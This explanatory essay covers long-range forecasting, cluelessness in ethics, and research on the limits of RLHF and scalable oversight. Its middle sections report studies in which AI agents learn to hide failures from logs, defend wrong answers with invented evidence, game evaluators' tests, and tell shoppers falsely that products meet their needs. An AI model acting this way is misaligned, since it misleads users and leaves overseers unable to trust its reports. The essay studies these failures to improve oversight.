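Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts whose outcomes were already known in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but learned very little from them. Many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast said that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or just widespread use of several ordinary ones. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the number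 depends on how a city is defined, and the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so someone who was right half the time could have been well calibrated or badly overconfident. There was usually no simple benchmark to show whether the questions were easy. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody involved in even the best-known exercises seems to have checked the results afterward. Few studies could show why some forecasters did better than others, which anyone hoping to train evaluators would need to know.

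Delay may affect honesty as well as learning. According to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), forecasters' time preferences bias the probabilities they report. The effect is modest, with systematic bias adding about 0.011 to the Brier score on events without a fixed date, compared with 0.0023 on events with one.

The evidence is better for short forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, mostly asked about events one to six months away. Muehlhauser reports that about a year before questions closed, ordinary participants were roughly no better than chance at giving the right answer a probability above 50%. The tournament's best performers (superforecasters) did substantially better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Their accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods too, but we can't tell from the tournament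 whether it does over ten years or more.

### The argument from cluelessness

Some philosophers think the difficulty goes beyond slow feedback. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that people are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of what they do. The target was consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Lenman's paper set out the argument in nine steps, which come down to these four:

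1. Many actions affect which people will exist, either directly or through a chain of small effects.
2. Those people's actions have effects of their own, so the foreseeable consequences of an action are a tiny part of the total.
3. If the total makes an action right or wrong, people can hardly ever tell which actions are right.
4. This would apply even to Hitler's starting the Holocaust, which was obviously wrong, so consequentialism is false.

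Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* illustrates the first step with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds. If any of them conceive a child that day, the delay will probably change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. Greaves adds that the problem extends beyond consequentialism, because consequences matter to some extent on any plausible moral theory.

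Greaves argues that an act's distant effects neither fade away nor cancel out completely. The number of people affected grows with each generation. And if an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would be about 80 units from zero on average. Other philosophers defend a version of the idea that effects fade. They argue that if chance events are common enough, two alternative acts leave open very similar ranges of possible futures, much as two large random samples from one population resemble each other.

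Greaves instead answers Lenman by appealing to expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her. Neither possibility is more plausible than the other, so we should give them equal probability, and they cancel out when we compare the expected value of the two acts. That leaves only the foreseeable benefit to the old lady.

Lenman had anticipated this reply, and objected that it needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favors none of them. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the covers. The chance of a red one is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten colors including red. Greaves accepts that the unlimited version fails,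 but argues that some restricted version must be true, since medical statistics relies on similar assumptions, and that it clearly applies to mirror-image stories.

Another reply to Lenman, *Clues for consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014), argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of a single act. *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey, 2012), also a reply to Lenman, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than general skepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in an external world.

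Greaves thinks a different kind of case is more serious. Suppose an AI advises a donor to pay for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, in contrast to the simple cluelessness of the old lady's case, and also sees it in decisions about going to war or raising taxes to pay for schools. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

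### Hard to forecast, or no reason to favor either option

A choice can be clear even when its consequences are very hard to forecast. Suppose the evidence on the policy with a benefit of 5 narrows the annual risk of disaster only to between 0.01% and 0.15%. The top of that range is 15 times the bottom, but the expected harm over 25 years is at most 3.7, so accepting the policy is better wherever in that range the true risk lies.

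If the probability ranges from 0.1% to 0.4%, the policy's expected value runs from +2.5 to −4.5. An evaluator who can defend a single probability within that range can still reach a verdict. Greaves accepts that this may be the right approach, and that rational people may have to settle on a number. But if the evidence supports only the full range, expected value favors neither option.

Philosophers disagree about what to do then. A permissive rule allows either choice, because neither is worse on every probability in the range. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that such a rule, given how important and obscure indirect effects are, undermines many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed for doing the most good. Greaves finds it more natural to say that there is no settled fact about which choice is permissible, because this would explain why such decisions feel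 so uncomfortable. But Greaves also notes that people make everyday choices with the same structure, such as which job to take, without much distress.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. For the bednets, that might mean counting the children protected and leaving out the distant effects of population size. The main objection is that the resulting rankings can be circular, with A ranked above B, B above C and C above A.

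A newer argument starts from consequences that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2026) invited critiques of it in *Cluelessness*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum then held a competition that drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges' minds had "not been significantly changed". This is weak evidence that the replies fail, because all three judges had written papers on cluelessness and one of them was DiGiovanni.

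In one of the winning essays, Magnus Vinding criticized the permissive rule as too sensitive to outliers. In the policy example, raising the top of the first range from 0.15% to 0.21% would turn a clear case for accepting the policy into no verdict, even if almost every estimate in the range still favored accepting it. Vinding proposed degrees of justification instead.

Having no reason to favor either option is also different from knowing that the options are equal. If they are equal, a slight improvement to one makes it the better choice. For example, if the cumulative risk were known to be exactly 5%, raising the policy's benefit from 5 to 5.1 would make accepting it the better choice. But if the annual risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%, the expected value after the same improvement would still range from +2.6 to −4.4, and an evaluator still couldn't tell which option was better.

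RLHF can lose the distinction between policies that are equally good and policies that evaluators have no basis for comparing. If evaluators have no basis for choosing between policies A and B and split evenly, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the two equal rewards. A slightly improved version of A would then earn a higher reward than B, although nobody has found a reason to prefer it to B. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a pair impossible to compare, which avoids this problem only if evaluators recognize when they have no basis for a choice. The evaluator who read 9.5% as 0.4% would not have recognized this, because they would have felt sure of the answer.

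## Training on evaluators' mistaken beliefs, and rating by simulated outcomes

An evaluator's mistake can do more damage in training than in a single decision, because if evaluators keep making the same mistake, RLHF pushes the AI to exploit it. Evaluators may be wrong about what the AI did, perhaps because they saw only part of its work, or about the consequences of its advice.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

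Mathematical analyses of RLHF had usually assumed that evaluators see everything the AI does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped that assumption. In their model, the AI's actions lead to a sequence of states s with a true value G(s), but the evaluator sees only some observations o, such as a log file. The evaluator considers which sequences could have produced the log, and rates it by its expected value:

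apparent value(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to sequence s after seeing o. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns the apparent value, so it trains the AI to do whatever looks best in the log.

In one example, an AI agent has to install CUDA, software for running calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. A failed attempt normally leaves an error message, but the agent can suppress it, and the log then looks the same as if the agent had never tried. Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and that an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The evaluator then values the log at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its failures unless the evaluator is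 more than 83% (5/6) sure that a log with no mention of CUDA means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better than it would under the best policy because evaluators overestimate its results by more.

Suspicious evaluators cause a different problem. In another example, the agent may install NumPy, a Python library, and the default settings log only errors, so success is silent. A "verbose" option proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the evaluator doesn't want. Suppose that success is worth 5, a visible failure −1 and skipping the installation 0, that the extra text costs 1, and that half of all attempts succeed. The results depend on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that a silent log means success:

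| What the agent does | True expected value | Apparent value if the evaluator says 10% | Apparent value if the evaluator says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With the skeptical evaluator, training selects the verbose log, which proves that the work was done but lowers the true value by half a point. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimation of its work but makes the work itself worse. With the trusting evaluator, training selects skipping the installation, which is deceptive inflation again. No level of trust leads training to select the quiet installation, because skipping the installation always produces the silent log without any risk of a visible error.

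Lang and colleagues prove that, if a given state always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever training settles on a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. This difference must be larger for such a policy than for the best one, so the policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

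The problem comes from evaluators' mistaken beliefs about what the agent has learned to do, which are likely when training keeps changing it. Missing information alone isn't enough to cause the problem, because an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would rate the agent correctly on average, even without seeing a log.

### More convincing without being more correct

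The log examples use an artificial evaluator, whereas Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), or ten minutes to check a program.

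| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general-purpose reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to try. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't put in less effort.

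Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. The reward model for the questions was never given the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the first part of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It chose between two options and did no better than chance.

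Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training with the general-purpose reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two setups. Wen's team told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

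The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence that RLHF makes models misleading when the reward model has the information it needs. They do fit Lang and colleagues' account, since a reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme case of partial observation. The programming result is less compromised, because the training reward (passing the two simplest tests) resembled what evaluators really did. But about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, and the result depends on only ten students. Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

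### Modeling what the evaluator believed

One response is to give evaluators more information. Another is to work out what they believed and interpret their ratings in light of those beliefs. For example, evaluators approved of the robotic hand that blocked the camera because they thought it had grasped the object, so training could reward grasping.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation examples, with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them, while RLHF that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not fully determine the evaluator's values.

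They call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The ratings therefore can't show whether the evaluator would mind the suppression in that case, and a value function that strongly rewards suppression there would fit the feedback perfectly, no matter how many times the evaluator rated the same logs.

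It is also unrealistic to suppose that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of machine states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. For each piece of work:

true value = Σ (actual strength of each feature × value of that feature)

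rating = Σ (strength the evaluator believes it has × value of that feature)

Suppose an evaluator gives a valid program a rating of 1 without noticing its security flaw. If they never notice a flaw in any program, we can't learn from their ratings how much they dislike flaws, and a value function that rewards flaws would fit the ratings just as well. Adding one program whose flaw they do notice can resolve this. If that program is otherwise the same and they rate it −3, the flaw must be worth −4 to them. The first program's true value is then 1 − 4 = −3, even though the evaluator never changed their rating of 1.

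This works only if the developers know which flaw the evaluator missed. If they wrongly assume that the evaluator saw it, the rating of 1 looks like approval of flawed code.

Nobody has an exact list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement with an idea they call belief model covering. A substitute model covers the true one if, for any values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both the true value of everything the AI might do and the evaluator's rating of everything they might see. If the substitute also has no ambiguity, any values that fit the ratings within it give the right answer. The substitute doesn't need to use the same features as the person.

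However, a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. A richer substitute is more likely to cover the evaluator's way of thinking, but determining the values with it generally requires more varied ratings or some prior knowledge. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid and the evaluator sees it only from below. Assuming that mirror-image positions are equally good removes all the ambiguity the model would otherwise have.

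For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model. A second version of the model, prompted or fine-tuned to think like a typical evaluator, would supply the mistaken beliefs. They didn't test this second step, and they call it the most speculative part of the proposal because a model can imitate a human misconception in its output while still representing the truth internally.

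If it worked, the method would separate an evaluator's values from their factual errors, which ordinary RLHF can't do. But it assumes each feature has a fixed value to the evaluator. The people whose answers to the same kidney comparison changed between sessions had made no factual error that a belief model could correct.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

An evaluator who sees everything the AI did can still misjudge the consequences, and the AI may be the cause. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that advice affects both what people do and what they expect to happen. Ratings given straight after a conversation therefore reward an AI for raising expectations. Liang and colleagues define two ways of valuing the same advice:

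- Foresight value is the utility the person expects, given what they believe about the world after talking to the AI.
- Hindsight value is the utility that a world model expects. A world model is a system that predicts outcomes, and this one makes its predictions without seeing the conversation.

Both use the same preferences and account for how the advice affects the person's decision. But in hindsight value, the AI's words can't also change the predicted result of that decision.

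Suppose a shopper is considering a product that has a 30% chance of meeting their needs. Buying it is worth +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. A flattering description convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, so they buy it:

foresight value = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

hindsight value = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

Honest advice leaves the shopper's estimate at 30%, so they buy nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight value favors flattery by 0.8, while training on hindsight value favors honesty by 0.4. Exaggerating until the shopper is certain would add another 0.2 to the foresight value but wouldn't change the hindsight value, because the shopper was already going to buy.

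### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting to see how advice affects real people would be slow, and unethical if the advice is harmful. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome, as in their shopping experiments.

1. The researchers generate a scenario with three products, each with a price and eight features, and a customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features but the customer can't.
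2. The customer, played by a language model, asks the chatbot for advice.
3. The customer picks one of the products or leaves without buying.
4. The world model supplies the outcome. With partial hindsight, the customer learns about the product they bought. With oracle hindsight, they get the full information.
5. An evaluator compares conversations with two stores' chatbots, together with the outcomes, and picks the better service.
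6. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices, either through a reward model with a standard algorithm called PPO, or directly with a method called DPO that needs no separate reward model.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices made before step 4, as in ordinary RLHF. The experiment covered online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. The chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the evaluator and the world model, so no human ratings went into the training.

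The researchers measured true utility in a similar way to the example above. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $100 when $80 would have been enough scored 0.8. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, the averages after training were:

| What the evaluator rated | Training method | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
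|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| The conversation alone | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Conversation and simulated outcome | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Conversation and simulated outcome | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Same, with the chatbot's own model simulating outcomes | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Satisfaction with the ordinary RLHF chatbots rose during training while true utility fell. By the end, customers rated them nearly perfect but would have done better to leave without buying anything. Hindsight training raised utility to slightly above zero. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses.

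The decline came more from false claims than from ignorance. A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what a Llama-3-8B shopping assistant told customers about the feature they wanted. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed it was there 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterward. When the assistant had no information about the feature, that rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and these changed much less than its claims did.

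Hindsight training may also have made the models more truthful on other tasks. On one benchmark's tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF on shopping alone, and 0.50 after the hindsight version.

With partial hindsight, a chatbot could still mislead people in at least one way. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the expensive one. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. To see that they had overpaid, they would have needed to know about the cheaper one. People who judge a policy by its results likewise don't see how the alternatives would have turned out.

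### The study with human participants

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could keep or return it. Everyone rated the service again.

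| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so people couldn't tell from the conversation which chatbot was misleading them. The ratings differed only after people learned what they had bought. This is better evidence than Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments that feedback training can make a model more convincing than it deserves to be, because the chatbot had access to the facts throughout and misreported them. But the participants rated finished chatbots, which had learned to mislead through training on a language model's preferences.

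In a separate study, Liang and colleagues compared that language model with people. In all ten scenarios it preferred the same store as the majority of 30 participants, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring for shopping with one fixed requirement, but simulating individuals on less clear-cut questions is harder. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models predicting how a particular person had judged AI responses scored 0.45 on harmlessness and 0.50 on helpfulness, compared with 0.33 for random choice. Giving the models examples of that person's earlier judgments raised the scores only to 0.48 and 0.51.

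The human study didn't test value judgments, because the researchers told participants what to want and the outcome was an immediately available fact about a product. The study shows that people rate advice differently once they know such a fact, but not whether they would make better judgments about a simulated future in which the good and bad effects fall on different people.

### What changes when the consequences are decades away

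Liang and colleagues do have a mathematical result about longer horizons. If γ is the weight of each time step relative to the one before, simulating the outcome up to step N leaves an error in the difference between two policies of at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

The error shrinks as the simulation gets longer, at a rate that depends on γ. If each step is a year and every year counts 10% less than the one before, a 50-year simulation leaves out at most 0.5% of the largest possible difference. If every year counts 1% less, it leaves out up to 60%. With no discounting, the formula gives no limit. Choosing γ is a value judgment, like the choice to ignore everything after year five in the liver score.

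The bound also assumes that the simulated years are accurate. In the shopping experiments, using the chatbot's own smaller, less accurate model as the simulator instead of the 70-billion-parameter one lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. That is encouraging, but the simulators had to predict little more than whether a product with known features met a stated requirement. Simulating a health policy's effects in 2060 would require a kind of forecast that people have rarely made well, or even scored for accuracy.

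Liang and colleagues argue that a flawed world model still gives the AI no reason to mislead, because the model's errors don't depend on what the AI tells the person. The argument holds for errors that flattery could produce, but training can exploit other errors. Suppose an AI can recommend any of 100 policies, all worth 0, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. An AI trained on these estimates learns to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator is a copy of the AI under review, as in the smaller-model test, it will probably share the AI's blind spots.

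Comparing single simulated futures can also lead evaluators to prefer the worse option when disasters are rare. The earlier policy has a benefit of 5, a 9.5% chance of disaster and an expected value of −4.5. If an evaluator compares one simulated future under the policy with one in which nothing happens, the policy looks better about 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy then gets a reward 2.25 higher than rejecting it does, even if all the simulator's probabilities are correct. The shopping example avoids this problem only because its bad outcome is also the more common one. Evaluators would need to see many futures at once, or a summary of how often each outcome occurs, and then weigh the disaster against the benefit themselves.

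Work from 2026 suggests that researchers are lengthening simulations of people faster than they can show that the simulations are accurate. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 days of everyday behavior and scored the results for consistency and coherent development, which a simulation can have without matching what real people would do. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, notes that simulated users' trust and perceived risk rarely change over a conversation. This makes it hard to trace how advice affects decisions much later, which hindsight simulation needs to do.

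*Augur* (2026) directly tested whether simulated reactions improve decisions by giving AI models 50 decision cases with and without a simulation of how people would respond over time. The average gain fell about half a point short of the six percentage points that the researchers had set beforehand as the threshold for success. The simulation helped most on the cases that were hardest for the models. However, one model's score differed by 12 points between two runs under nominally the same conditions, so a gain of this size is difficult to tell from chance.

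Even with an accurate simulation, the evaluator would still have to make the value judgment. In the shopping experiments, the researchers fixed the utility in advance, so the outcome determined the score. There is no agreed utility function for a liver allocation rule, so someone would have to read about the simulated patients who lived and died under each version and decide which result was better.

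## Splitting a judgment into parts and using AI critiques

One person can't do a good job of reading about thousands of simulated patients and then weighing deaths on the waiting list against years of life gained. Two proposals from 2018 would divide such a judgment into parts small enough for a person to handle, and have AI systems do most of them. Researchers have done more testing of a simpler method, in which an AI points out possible flaws for the person to check.

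### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a cycle in which a model learns from a person who is using copies of that model as helpers.

1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines their answers into an overall one.
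2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, meaning which subquestions they ask and how they combine the results.
3. This second model takes the person's place and, with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give those answers directly, without breaking the question up.
5. The improved model becomes the helper in step 1, and the cycle repeats.

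At first the helper's answers are random, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to answer those. Once the helper can answer easy questions, the person can answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. If every question splits into five subquestions, four levels deep, the answer at the top draws on 625 questions at the bottom.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The person choosing asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong. The question about cost leads the person to ask how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, and then how much people care about the future for its own sake. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgments, and they hope the model will learn these along with the facts.

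The experiments used five much simpler toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and a hard-coded program took the person's place. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These results show that the cycle can work when someone already knows how to split the problem, but not that people can split a question about transit or livers.

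### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed a similar cycle built on RLHF. Developers first train an AI on tasks that people can evaluate alone. That AI then helps people evaluate a second AI's work on harder tasks, the second helps with a third, and so on. The models learn to produce work that assisted people rate highly rather than to imitate the answers those people would give, so they can still learn to exploit any mistakes that evaluators make despite the assistance.

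Suppose developers want an AI to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Leike and colleagues warn that these assessments must cover every aspect of the novel, because training may push anything left out in an arbitrary direction. The British liver score had a similar gap, since no part of it measured survival after year five. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose how to split up the evaluation and another point out what is missing.

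In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says the long-term ambition is for machines to do all the cognitive labor of evaluation so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences. He also warns that an assistant may learn to tell which tasks its overseers can't check, and behave differently on those. He doubts that anyone has a good system for judging economic policy even now, which suggests that some tasks may be too hard to evaluate even with several layers of assistance.

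### Summarizing books in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried task splitting on whole novels. A version of GPT-3 summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. Evaluators judged each summary using only the text it was made from, so they never had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

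For the final test, two people read each of 40 new books and rated the summaries out of 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries from any individual step, because errors from every level ended up in the final text.

Some of these errors came from the splitting. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a book in which resentment builds through many small details. Each is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary misses this major theme even if every chapter summary is good.

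### AI critiques

A critique model receives a question and an answer and writes a comment pointing out a specific flaw in the answer. The evaluator checks the comment and then rates the answer. This amounts to one layer of recursive reward modeling.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked some people to write summaries with a hidden flaw and others to find problems in them. Those who saw eight AI-written critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. The writers considered 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted group's, so the help didn't simply make people accept bad criticisms. However, the models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and the researchers saw no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger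 models.

Planting flaws is useful because the researchers know what evaluators should find, but it is harder to do with value judgments. If someone changes the liver score's horizon from five years to ten, evaluators may disagree about whether the change is a flaw or an improvement.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but it also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own critiques.

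McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second evaluator who read the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second evaluators did this 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and these may already have been worse. The researchers didn't test whether ratings made with critiques train a better model. They note that critics could introduce new, consistent biases, which are the kind of error that a model trained with RLHF learns as a preference.

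### Sandwiching

In real use, nobody will know whether assisted evaluators got the right answer. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to test this in advance, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts use the AI to do the task as well as they can, without expert help, and the experts then grade the result.

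Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which people could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. One task used specialized exam questions, and the other used questions about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit. They used published accuracy estimates instead of live experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
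|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted majority of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

Assistance closed a little over half the gap between individual non-experts and experts. But each column covers only four people, because the researchers excluded one person per task who had beaten the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. The group was wrong on 19% of the exam questions it answered with the highest confidence the scale allowed.

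Participants found the model less useful for interpretation, such as identifying a story's message, because it tended to make things up. The same may happen with value judgments, which also can't be settled by finding a sentence in the text. Sandwiching is also harder to apply to value judgments, because it needs experts whose answers count as correct. A liver specialist knows more than a layperson about survival, but not necessarily about how to weigh a young patient's later years against an older patient's next five. Researchers could instead compare people's quick, assisted judgments with those the same people reach after long reflection.

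### Recent measurements with human evaluators

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent test of assisted evaluators, concerns facts. People recruited online checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker split each of the same sentences into claims and searched for evidence on each claim. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%.

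People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% to 60.5%). Using the human majority's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The AI helped most when it showed people only its search results and quoted evidence and left the verdict to them, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When it also showed its reasoning and verdict, people did not do significantly better than they did alone, because they did worse where the AI was wrong.

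Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, because the assisted ratings were collected later. In a further round, experienced raters working without help brought the combined system to 90.3%, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy.

*EduPanel* (2026) studied a task closer to a judgment of quality. Experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their ratings about as often after an incorrect assessment (21%) as after a correct one (17%), so noticing an error often made no difference to the final rating.

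AI critics also overlook some kinds of flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and favored specific, conventional-looking methods even when those methods contained the flaw. The paper calls its accuracy figures optimistic because real proposals can have several weaknesses that interact.

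### How errors accumulate

Suppose a verdict on a policy depends on twenty independent sub-judgments, each right 95% of the time, and all twenty must be right. The chance of that is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To be 95% sure of the whole verdict, each sub-judgment would have to be right 99.7% of the time. Checking and redundancy recover much of the loss:

| Arrangement | Accuracy of each sub-judgment | Chance that all twenty are right |
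|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 95% | 36% |
| One evaluator, plus a reviewer who catches 44% of errors | 97.2% | 57% |
| Majority of three independent evaluators | 99.3% | 86% |
| Majority of five independent evaluators | 99.9% | 98% |

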